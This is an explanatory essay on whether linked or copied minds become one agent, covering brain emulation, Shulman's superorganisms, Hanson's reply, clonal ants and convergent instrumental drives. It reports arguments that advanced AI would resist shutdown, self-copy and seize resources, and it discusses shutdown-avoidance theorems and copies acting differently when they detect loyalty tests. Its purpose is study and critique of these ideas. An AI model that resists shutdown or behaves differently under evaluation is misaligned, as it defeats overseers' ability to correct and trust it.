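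The usual argument for completeness is a "money pump". Suppose a woman has the egg and a dollar, and has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, with or without the dollar. She may trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she can see the offers coming and her preferences are otherwise consistent, this rule never requires her to act against a preference. If she can't see them coming, the loss may be due to her ignorance rather than her preferences.

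This answers the money pump, but John and David's problem is slightly different, because they miss a gain instead of being tricked into a loss. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid this too, if they choose between whole plans instead of judging each swap separately. Under his rule, they reject any plan that is worse than another available plan, and later avoid options worse than something they could have had earlier. He proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain.

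Petersen also argues that this rule doesn't in effect complete the agents' preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent in effect completes its preferences when it picks a plan.

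The two sides are closer than they seem. Petersen's argument suggests that if John and David planned ahead, they could adopt the plan in the second row of the table without first agreeing on a utility function. But Critch and Russell prove that if people can also choose between plans at random, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. So once a group has settled on such a plan, an observer can always find weights that make the group look like one agent. The weights may only describe the deal the members happened to make, and John and David could still have separate goals.

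### What the economist and the physicist would gain

Suppose the physicist and the economist can each veto the other's proposals. Publishing is worth 10 to the physicist and −4 to the economist, trading in secret is worth −4 to the physicist and 10 to the economist, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The physicist vetoes the trade and the economist vetoes publication, so they do nothing. If they agreed to choose between publishing and trading by coin toss, each would expect to gain 3, so both have a reason to sign such an agreement.

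After the toss, one of them has a reason to back out. If the coin favours publication, the economist will lose 4, which he could avoid by cutting the link before she publishes. The contract helps both of them only if it still binds the loser. A court might enforce it, or he might keep his word, but in either case they would remain two agents with an agreement. They would come closer to being one agent if signing changed what they wanted, so that he no longer minded losing. Wentworth and Lorell treat contracts and self-modification as much the same thing, since both could produce the same choices. But the difference matters when counting agents, because someone who has only signed a contract still has his old goals and may act on them.

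The two would also have to agree on how much weight each person gets in a contract that covers all their future choices, and both would like more. Private information makes this harder. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of something, no voluntary arrangement can in general guarantee that they will trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises it, because each is tempted to misstate their valuation. A link that showed how much the economist wanted the money would remove this obstacle, so it might help the pair reach a contract even if it did nothing to merge their goals.

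Wentworth and Lorell accept that their argument assumes the members have the same beliefs about which offers they will receive. If the economist and the physicist have different beliefs, they may not find odds that suit them both, though they could perhaps add bets or insurance to the deal. Their model also includes only results. If the economist values making his own decisions, he loses something by giving up his veto, and the pizza example leaves out that loss.

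An unexpected offer could help show whether the two had become one agent or had only signed a good contract. Suppose a university offers them a laboratory if they delay publication by three months, and their contract doesn't mention such an offer. If they had become one agent, they would weigh the laboratory against the delay as they weighed everything else. If they were still two, they might have to negotiate again, and the economist might ask for a share of the laboratory's budget before he agreed.

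## Forecasts for linked and copied brain emulations

The economist and the physicist need a contract because each could gain by acting independently. Some forecasters think emulations could cooperate without one. They expect some emulations to merge and others to form large groups of copies that would willingly die for the group. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so these forecasts can't be checked against a real case.

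### How far brain emulation has got

The largest complete wiring diagram of any brain is that of a male fruit fly. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

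An emulation needs more than a wiring diagram, which leaves out much of how each neuron behaves. Researchers learn about that behaviour by recording living brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no team has recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a tiny worm. The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But recording every neuron in a large brain may be physically impossible, so anyone emulating a human would have to infer much of the neurons' behaviour from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

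In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. Its virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. But the model brain largely lacks the ability to learn, and the team chose by hand how a few of its neurons would steer the body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.

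Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain emulation is faithful, as a University of Washington team showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained an extra network between the two until the fly walked. It walked without any copy of a fly's brain, using neurons modeled on an animal that has no legs. Conversation would be a similarly weak test of an emulated economist, because a program might talk just like him without having his goals.

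*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Both may arrive sooner because AI has already reduced the labour of tracing neurons, though better tracing does not solve the problem of recording neural activity.

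### Three ways to join two minds

Sotala and Valpola offer the most detailed account of how minds might merge. The simplest way would be to connect two brains directly, much as the corpus callosum connects the hemispheres. They expect this to produce a single conscious process with access to both brains' knowledge, though it could still attend to only one thing at a time. If someone later cut the connection, there would be two minds again, and neither could access the other's knowledge.

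Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to give each person an exocortex, an artificial device that works as an extra piece of cortex. Once a person's brain had learned to use it, engineers could connect it to someone else's. The two people could then pay attention to different things while storing what they learned in a shared memory. The plan rests on three assumptions:

1. *The cortex processes all kinds of information in roughly the same way.* When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area in young animals, that area came to represent sights. Adults who receive pictures as patterns of touch on the tongue at first feel a tickle and later begin to see. An exocortex might therefore need only one general method.
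2. *Attention comes from competition between signals.* An exocortex that took part in this competition would become part of the person's own thinking.
3. *The cortex can move information from place to place.* Long-term memories first form in a structure called the hippocampus and gradually move to the cortex. Memories might move into an exocortex in the same way, until it could take over from an ageing brain.

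The last of these would also be a way to become an emulation. Sotala and Valpola's third route begins with two people who are already emulations and connects them in software.

Their second assumption comes from the theory of biased competition. Each area of the cortex mainly represents its own inputs, such as shapes or sounds. When an area could represent several things, they compete, and signals from other areas favour whichever fits what those areas are already representing. The winners reinforce each other until most of the cortex represents the same object. Sotala and Valpola argue that this is how a brain comes to have one focus of attention, and that two well-connected brains would come to share one in the same way.

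Suppose a price chart and an equation compete for attention in both the economist's brain and the physicist's, and the link adds half of each person's original signal to the other's.

| | Price chart | Equation | Attention goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist alone | 6 | 5 | Price chart |
| Physicist alone | 4 | 9 | Equation |
| Economist linked | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 | Equation |
| Physicist linked | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9 + 2.5 = 11.5 | Equation |

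The link has turned the economist's attention to the equation without anyone asking him to look at it. This could happen only after his cortex had learned what the physicist's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people could learn a standard code for their exocortices once, like a common language, and then link up with strangers immediately.

All this concerns attention, and two people who attend to the same equation can still disagree about whether to publish it. If plans compete in the same way, a link between the right areas might settle choices too. But the simulations Sotala and Valpola cite reproduce features of attention, such as searching for an object, and not the resolution of conflicts between people's goals.

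They also treat it as established that cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds, each with its own preferences. Pinto's team and others dispute this. If a split-brain patient still has one mind, we can't infer from the operation that adding similar connections between two people would turn two minds into one. Even if the patient has two minds, there is little evidence that their preferences differ.

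### Who would agree to merge?

People might refuse to merge even if merging were easy. Sotala and Valpola point out that two people with opposed ideologies would have little reason to join, and that people can be wrong about what they want. A merger could also produce new preferences that neither person expected. Even a shared preference can prevent a merger if both people want to preserve their own identities, though they could copy themselves and let the copies merge.

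A merger would also expose secrets, including other people's. The economist might not mind the physicist knowing about his own finances but feel bound to keep his clients' finances private. Each would have to trust that the other was honest and not mistaken about their own goals. If people could edit emulations, an enemy could damage a group by building a mind with a hidden flaw and sending it to join.

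Sotala and Valpola think some minds would merge as a kind of trade. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might join one devoted to Sweden's, and the merged mind would pursue both. They claim that, unlike partners in an ordinary alliance, neither could then betray the other. This is true only if the merger combines their goals and can't be undone. But they also say that merged minds may want to split, and they leave open whether this would always be possible.

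Despite these obstacles, they expect that minds willing to merge could come to outnumber the rest:

1. An emulation that earns more can afford more computing power, and so more copies of itself.
2. The copies start with the same skills and attitudes, whereas children may have very different attitudes from their parents.
3. A small advantage can therefore have huge effects. If one worker was a tenth of a per cent better than the next best and didn't mind being copied, every employer might choose copies of that worker.
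4. If merging makes minds more productive, those who don't care about preserving their identities will merge, earn more and multiply.
5. Eventually, a large share of the population may be indifferent to who they are.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and there is no evidence yet that merging would make minds more productive. The argument also doesn't show that the survivors would share goals, since a mind can be indifferent to its own identity and still be fanatically loyal to one country. Employers would pay for whatever worked best, which might be millions of separate copies under contract.

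### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups whose members could act together without links between their brains. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, typically copies of the same person, who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Human beings might accept this role for several reasons. Someone might regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting a night out, so long as another copy from the previous evening carried on. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer took the opposite view. A copy might also believe it would die and accept this for a cause, as some soldiers do.

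The economic advantage comes from being able to delete copies freely. An employer could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a worker produced 10 units in her best hour but averaged 4 an hour over a day that included sleep, repeating her best hour would multiply output by 2.5. Employers could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others. Self-interested copies would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would consent to it.

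Shulman thinks the same methods could preserve loyalty:

1. Save an emulation that appears to have the right motives.
2. Run copies of it in staged situations, give them psychological tests and examine their software.
3. If they prove loyal, start new copies from the same saved state to do the work.
4. Delete each copy before its experiences can change its values much.

These tests would be far more thorough than any that employers can give human applicants. They still might not reproduce every temptation a copy would meet, and a copy that realised it was in a test might behave differently. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new version after a worker has learned what the job requires, but that version has had new experiences, so someone would have to test its loyalty again.

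If the methods worked, a superorganism could fill a whole police force or army with copies that had the same values. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies and might regard the loss as minor. More hopefully, he also suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through inspection teams with members from every side.

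A superorganism of this kind would have one set of goals and would act together when its members' lives were at stake. But its members would make decisions separately, and one copy wouldn't know what another had just learned until someone told it. They would be many agents with the same goals, and perhaps also a group agent if they had a reliable way of making joint decisions. The linked economist and physicist, by contrast, have a rich connection but different goals.

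### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that beings with the same values can coordinate better, but thinks the benefit may be small and the drawbacks large.

He starts with scale. Organisms and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small units, such as a brain or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. Even if emulations made loyalty easier to achieve, we should expect somewhat larger loyal groups, not a worldwide one. The comparison is imperfect because no nation has consisted of copies of one person. But Hanson's explanation for the pattern would apply to copies too. The parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and their values may change as they do.

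According to Hanson, Shulman seems to think of values as a small file that one could install unchanged throughout a large mind. Values may instead be mixed up with everything else a mind contains, which would make it hard to find and remove differences in values. It would also be hard to link minds and transfer only knowledge.

Constantly restarting from one saved version would also waste what the copies learn. Suppose one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent contract lawyer. There may be no way to combine them, and the copy with the best average performance may be worse at surgery than the surgeon and worse at contract law than the lawyer. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex, if it worked, would help by letting both skills enter a shared memory. Superorganisms would therefore have a strong reason to develop links between their members.

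Hanson doubts that people could be made more loyal without losing something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped them to work in loyal teams. This is his least convincing point, because evolution has also rewarded people for cheating their teams when they could get away with it. It may therefore be possible to increase loyalty without making anyone less able.

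His alternative is property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. Farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land produced too little, without needing to share their neighbours' values. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people, so applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

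Hanson's copies and Shulman's would both stop running at a scheduled time, but a copy bound only by a contract might escape if it could, and someone would have to stop it. Contracts are weakest where nobody can enforce them, as between countries at war, which is where Shulman's argument is strongest. Neither writer estimates how much it would take to make copies loyal, so their disagreement about the size of these groups is unresolved.

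### Ants that are almost clones

Shulman compares his groups to colonies of social insects, whose workers often give up reproduction and sometimes their lives. Biologists trying to explain why such colonies are peaceful pay more attention to how closely the insects are related and whether they punish one another than to how well they communicate.

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes two explanations for why workers destroy eggs laid by other workers. The first is that workers favour the males most closely related to them. In bees and ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs, and a worker shares about a quarter of her genes with the queen's sons. If the queen mated with only one male, the worker shares three-eighths with another worker's sons, so based on relatedness alone, she should let them live. If the queen mated with many males, that share falls towards one-eighth,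 and she should prefer the queen's sons. The second explanation is that egg-laying by workers makes the colony less efficient. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that relatedness is only part of the explanation and that efficiency also matters.

The clonal raider ant resembles a group of copied emulations much more closely. Its colonies have no queen, and the workers reproduce without mating. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* gives their relatedness within a colony as 0.996, where 1 means genetically identical. All the ants normally lay eggs during one phase and care for the young during the next.

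Yet these ants kill sisters that reproduce out of step with the colony's cycle, as Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) found in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*. The killings help the colony keep alternating between the two phases.

The example shows that nearly perfect copying doesn't remove the need for enforcement. It is weaker evidence that copies have conflicting goals. A later study, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), traces the attacks to a fault in the victim's body, so the colony may be removing defective members, much as the immune system destroys damaged cells. A superorganism would probably need a similar process, since even a loyal copy could suffer a software error.

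Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) discuss how policing in insect colonies can deter workers from laying eggs. If nestmates destroy nearly every egg a worker lays, she may do better not to lay any, even though her interests still differ from theirs. A well-policed network of human minds might look as harmonious as such a colony. To find out whether its members shared goals, an observer would need to know what they did when they thought nobody could catch them.

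The comparison with ants is also limited. Natural selection can favour an ant that dies for her sisters, because they pass on the same genes. But an emulation of a human would have human motives, and people do not generally value others in proportion to shared genes. Identical twins have essentially the same DNA, yet most would regard one twin's death as a loss even if the other lived.

### Copies of one person and networks of strangers

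Copying the economist exactly would produce two people with the same character, memories and plans. If the computer could keep only one of them running, both would say "I want to go on living", but they would want different things, because each "I" refers to a different person. They would still share the wish to provide for the economist's children, since both have the same children in mind.

| What happens | Copy A's wish to survive | Copy B's wish to survive | Both copies' wish to provide for the children |
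|---|---|---|---|
| Only A continues | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied |
| Only B continues | Frustrated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Neither continues | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated |

Copies who cared only about the children could toss a coin, and neither would have any reason to cheat. But if each also wants to survive, the loser has a strong reason to back out, even if both know exactly the same facts and reason in the same way. In Harsanyi's terms, they still have two utility functions, and a group serving both would have to weigh them.

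Suppose the original economist learns, before he is copied, that A will later be able to give up one year of life so that B gains three. If he cares equally about both successors, he will want A to agree. But copying a selfish person produces selfish copies, and if each copy cares only about its own future, A will refuse. Shulman points out that someone in the original's position would therefore have a reason to change his successors in advance, so that they cared about each other as much as about themselves.

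Copies would nonetheless be much easier to link than strangers. Right after copying, a pattern of activity would mean the same thing in both brains, so they could probably skip most of the learning that the economist and the physicist would need. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, adds that once two copies had worked out how to share knowledge, every other copy of that person could use the method. He also thinks copies could trust each other as much as they trust themselves. That trust may be limited, however, because if the economist knows he would be tempted to make a secret trade, he knows his copy would be too.

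New copies would also gain little knowledge by linking, because each already knows what the other knows. The economist wanted to join the physicist because she understood things he didn't. He could instead send a copy of himself to study physics for ten years and then link with it. By then the copy would have something to teach him, but it would also have new friends, habits and ambitions, and it might believe that physicists ought to publish their results.

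Nobody knows how quickly the goals of emulated copies would drift apart. The raider ants have near-identical genes but show lasting differences in behaviour. Even in colonies of six, some ants consistently spend more time outside the nest than others. In the fruit-fly map, under 5 per cent of the neurons in a male's brain are either absent from females or differ between the sexes, but these neurons are concentrated in areas involved in decisions, and help males and females respond differently to the same things. These differences between the sexes suggest that two brains could be alike in most respects and still make different choices. However, they come mainly from genes and development, so we can't use them to estimate how fast experience would change an emulation.

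A permanent link might slow the drift by giving each copy the other's experiences as they happened. This would keep their knowledge similar without deleting anyone, a clear advantage over Shulman's method. It might also keep their values similar, if people's values change mostly because of what they experience.

### Do bandwidth and copying decide the outcome?

Some forecasters think that whether separate units merge into a larger one depends largely on how fast they can communicate and how accurately they can copy themselves. On this view, people remain individuals because speech is slow and nobody can copy a brain. Emulations would not have these limits, so they would tend to merge unless something prevented it.

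Sotala made a similar argument about communication. He described an airliner's crew, who begin adjusting the altitude while the captain is still answering flight control. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. Sotala reasoned that groups sharing information faster will outcompete others, and that very fast links would make the members lose some individuality.

The crew work almost as one system, but each also has a strong reason to help the others, because they would probably all die in a crash. Pilots from rival airlines would still compete for the last landing slot even if they had an equally good radio link. Faster communication helps people carry out a shared aim, but it can also help them bargain or cheat. The Hogan twins fought over dinner even though their link carried tastes between their brains.

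Accurate copying is similarly limited because it reproduces whatever goals the original had, and copies share only some of those goals. The raider ants copy themselves almost perfectly and communicate far more slowly than linked brains would, yet they still act together, although they kill some of their own. This suggests that a group can be highly coordinated without a fast link if its members' interests coincide and they remove those that malfunction.

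Link speed and copying accuracy probably matter most in combination with other conditions. A fast link is more likely to merge two people if it reaches the parts of the brain that weigh one wish against another. Accurate copying is more likely to produce a united group if the original cares mainly about outcomes that don't depend on which copy is which. Two copies of the economist would both want the children's school fees paid, regardless of which copy paid them, but they could disagree about which of them gets to live with the children, even with the fastest link anyone could build.

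## Which convergent drives a linked group would have

Two copies of the economist who disagree about where his children should live would both still want to stay in existence, think clearly and have money, because these things help with almost any plan. Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that nearly all intelligent agents would want such things, however strange their goals. If so, an outsider could predict some of what a network of linked minds would do without knowing its members' goals. But the argument was developed for single agents, and its predictions change if the network contains several.

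### From almost any goal to the same few subgoals

Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a powerful robot designed only to win at chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't win games while off. He argues that it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something counteracts them.

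The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a list of five:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- *Keeping its final goals.* An agent whose goals change will stop pursuing the ones it has now.
- *Better cognition.* Knowledge and intelligence lead to better decisions.
- *Better technology.* Good tools produce more of what an agent wants from the same inputs.
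- *Resources.* Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

A drive in this sense doesn't have to be an urge. Bostrom points out that filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals, because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody feels driven to do it.

1. An agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, that depends on the future.
2. The five things on the list would make success more likely for a wide range of such goals, in a wide range of situations.
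3. An intelligent agent will probably notice this.
4. It is therefore likely to pursue them, unless the costs outweigh the benefits.

The argument for convergent drives assumes that one agent holds a lasting goal and that whoever makes the sacrifices gets the benefits. The economist and the physicist might not meet either condition. If they are a coalition, their joint plans last only as long as their agreement, and one of them may make sacrifices that benefit the other.

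Omohundro considered agents made of several parts, and said that such a group often behaves irrationally because its parts, though each rational, conflict. Suppose the economist wants to work in Memphis, the physicist wants to work in New York, and they take turns driving a shared car. Each drives sensibly towards their own goal, but together they go back and forth and waste petrol. Omohundro expected competition and self-improvement to remove such waste. But the dispute over coherence arguments showed that a group might avoid it without acquiring a single set of goals.

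### What the theorems prove

The main formal support comes from a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner and his colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to, and neither set can be reached in any other way. They prove that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the action with more possible futures is at least as likely to be best.

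In a simplified case, an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose between two rooms. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes. Being off comes first in two of them, so the agent does better to stay on in the other four. With nine rooms, it would do better to stay on in nine-tenths of the possible rankings.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier tried to model the pursuit of resources more directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model, like the one Turner and colleagues used, has a single agent making the choices, and that agent divides its resources among different regions of the world.

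Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and never leave. But a sensible agent would presumably see that these states are much alike, so their number is not a good guide to what it will do. For the same reason, we cannot conclude that agents will avoid shutdown merely because "off" is a single state.

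The theorem could favour either keeping or cutting the link, depending on whose options we count. Cutting it might be like switching off a single agent made from the economist and the physicist. But if the two are separate agents, cutting it would leave open a great many futures, including all the lives they could lead apart.

Other critics doubt the list of drives is right. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random, and asks what it would probably choose. In any single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds only three general biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its current desires (at least in many simple cases), and towards having more choices later.

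The last of these appears in a game that offers an agent a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, it has only a one in ten chance of liking the first prize best, so it will probably wait. Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources or better cognition. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to get rich.

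Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He defines power roughly as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that in several precise senses, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose more of it. But he also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other nine. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with equal chances of the rest.

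| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. The economist might mainly want to avoid ruin, while the physicist might care only about winning a particular prize. They could then disagree about both what would make them more powerful and what to do with the power.

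An agent with several goals may decline to pursue something even if it would help with nearly every goal. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reason not to infer from the theorems that a linked group would try to take over the world, but the group might still pursue survival and resources in more modest ways.

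### Survival of the whole or of the parts

How the five drives would work depends on which of the three possible outcomes the link produces.

| Drive | One agent | Stable group agent | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Protects whatever carries its goals, probably including the link | Protects its decision procedure, while members protect themselves | Members protect themselves and their ability to leave |
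| Keeping goals | Protects the merged goals | Protects its aims and rules, which members may try to change | Members protect their own goals from each other |
| Better cognition | Improves whichever part is most useful | Improves whatever helps joint decisions | Members want each other's help but fear being outwitted |
| Better technology | Weighs the costs and benefits to the whole | Does the same within its rules | Members may oppose tools that make them dispensable |
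| Resources | Seeks a larger total | Seeks a larger budget for its own aims | Members seek larger shares |

If the economist and the physicist became one agent, that agent would have a reason to stop anyone from cutting the link, since the two people left afterwards might each pursue only part of what it wanted. But it might have no reason to protect both bodies. If it could carry on just as well in the physicist's brain alone, it might give up the economist's body to save its plans, much as a person might agree to lose a leg.

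A group agent's survival depends on its procedure rather than on particular people, so a court can last for centuries as its judges retire and die. A group agent also has to act through its members, who may refuse to die for it. A linked pair with a good constitution might therefore try to recruit a successor to the economist, while the economist tried to make a successor unnecessary.

In a coalition, each member would value the link only for what it brought them. Each would also want a switch that could cut the link, even if they never expected to use it, because the threat of leaving helps in bargaining. The same switch would endanger a single agent. If a linked pair voluntarily dismantled the switch, that would be some evidence that they had merged, or at least that they trusted each other a great deal.

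For emulations, survival may depend even less on bodies. Bostrom suggests that software agents able to swap memories, skills and personalities might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct people. We might then count agents by following their final goals through time. Such an agent could lose any particular body or memory and still survive, as long as it kept its final goals.

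### Whose goals the link protects

Before linking, the drive to preserve their goals gives both the economist and the physicist a reason to refuse a full merger, because it might change what they want. Once they have merged, the same drive would give the new agent a reason to protect its new goals. It would have no general reason to restore the old ones, so the merger could become permanent.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents must protect their goals. Suppose the economist agrees to a merger that will remove his wish for secrecy, and the merged person then publishes the equation. Publication happens only after he has stopped wanting secrecy. On their view, he never fails to take the necessary means to a goal he has at the time, so giving up the goal is not irrational. They claim only that this kind of rationality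 allows agents to give up their goals, not that agents usually will.

A critic replies that the economist made a mistake when he agreed to merge, because he still wanted secrecy then and had to keep wanting it in order to get it. The reply seems right if the economist cares about what happens in the future. He wants his children to have the money next year, not just to avoid feeling disappointed, and removing that wish through a merger would not get their school fees paid. The reply is weaker for goals that matter to someone only while he has them, such as a craving for a cigarette.

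In a coalition, members would also have to protect their goals from each other. Since a direct link might lead the physicist to mistake the economist's wishes for her own, she would have a reason to filter what came through, and so would he. But these filters would block some of the direct interaction that might have made them one agent, so they could help keep the group a coalition.

### Smarter partners and better tools

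Agents do not always want to be cleverer. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. He also cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

If the economist and the physicist were one agent, the economist could safely forget his physics, because the agent would still have hers. In a coalition, forgetting it would leave him dependent on someone who could withhold her help or demand more for it, so he might spend months learning things she already knew. He would want her to become a better physicist, but he would be less happy if that also made her better at finding loopholes in their contract.

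Technology raises similar problems. Bostrom observes that mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them because the machines would make their skills obsolete. Software that could forecast crashes as well as the economist would make the pair richer but would also make him less necessary. A single agent would install it. A group agent probably would too, and might then let the economist go. In a coalition, he would have a reason to veto it unless his partner guaranteed his share.

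Bostrom also explains that even a world government might avoid some inventions if it was not sure of staying united, because they could help rebels or make a breakup more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the pair, but only to what they do openly. They would have little reason to work together on a device that could disable one person's half of the network, but each would be strongly tempted to build one secretly to use against the other.

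### A project that makes the pair richer and one member poorer

Suppose the economist and the physicist each control 50 units of computing power. A project would raise the total to 150 but leave her with 110 and him with 40.

| | Physicist | Economist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Project | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Project, and she gives him 30 | 80 | 70 | 150 |

An agent that cared only about the total would accept the project. It would not care which half of the network held the extra units, just as you don't care which pocket holds your money. In a coalition whose members care only about their own units, the economist would refuse, because he would lose 10 units.

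She could change his mind by promising him a share of her gain. Any transfer of more than 10 and less than 60, such as 30, would leave them both better off. With the transfer, the coalition makes the same choice as the single agent. But once she has 110, she would be 30 better off if she broke a promise to pay him 30. If he foresees this, he will refuse the project, and both will stay at 50.

He need not be certain that she will pay. If *p* is the probability that she does, he expects to end up with 40 + 30*p* units, which is more than 50 if *p* is above one third. If she promised 50 units instead, *p* would only have to be above one fifth, though she would also be more tempted to break the larger promise.

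A stable group agent might have a rule of accepting every project that raises the total. Both members could have good reason to adopt this rule in advance. If each was equally likely to be the one who gained, each would expect to have (110 + 40) / 2 = 75 units after a project like this one. The rule would be harder to keep if the economist lost several times in a row, or if both could see that future projects would favour physicists.

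### Can inspecting a mind make its promises credible?

People already have ways of making promises credible. The physicist could deposit 30 of her original 50 units with a third party, who would release them to the economist when the project was finished. But there may not be anyone they both trust, or she may need all her units for the project. A link might then help by letting him look at her intentions.

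Suppose he thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that she would pay. Without more evidence he expects 47.5 units from the project, so he refuses. Now suppose he can inspect her mind with a test that passes everyone who would pay and a fifth of those who wouldn't. If she passes, the probability that she will pay rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 62.5 per cent. He then expects almost 59 units and accepts.

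The result depends heavily on how hard the inspection is to fool. If four-fifths of those who wouldn't pay could learn to pass, passing would raise the probability only to about 29 per cent. He would expect just under 49 units and refuse again, even though a quarter of the people he might be dealing with are honest.

A perfect inspection could also fail, because the physicist might sincerely intend to pay and later change her mind. Gallow describes two theories of how a rational agent should treat its own plans. A "resolute" agent chooses the best plan and sticks to it, even when it would do better to abandon it. A "sophisticated" agent expects to do whatever seems best at each later stage and plans around that. If the physicist is sophisticated, she knows that she will not want to pay once the project is over. The economist can learn this by inspecting her mind, but the inspection won't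 change it. The physicist would need some way to bind her later self, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

Bostrom suggests that an agent could bind itself by changing what it wants. She could make keeping her promises one of her final goals and let the economist check that she had made the change. The drive to keep one's goals would then help them, because it would give her a reason not to remove the new goal later. If Southan, Ward and Semler were right, though, she could drop it without being irrational, and the economist would want a firmer guarantee than her rationality.

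Shulman adds safeguards to the joint inspection teams he proposes for rival groups of emulations. The inspectors would work inside a program whose code everyone could read, and each could raise an alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide secret codes in them. The team would also be regularly reset to a saved state, so that nobody could use what the inspectors learned to plan an attack.

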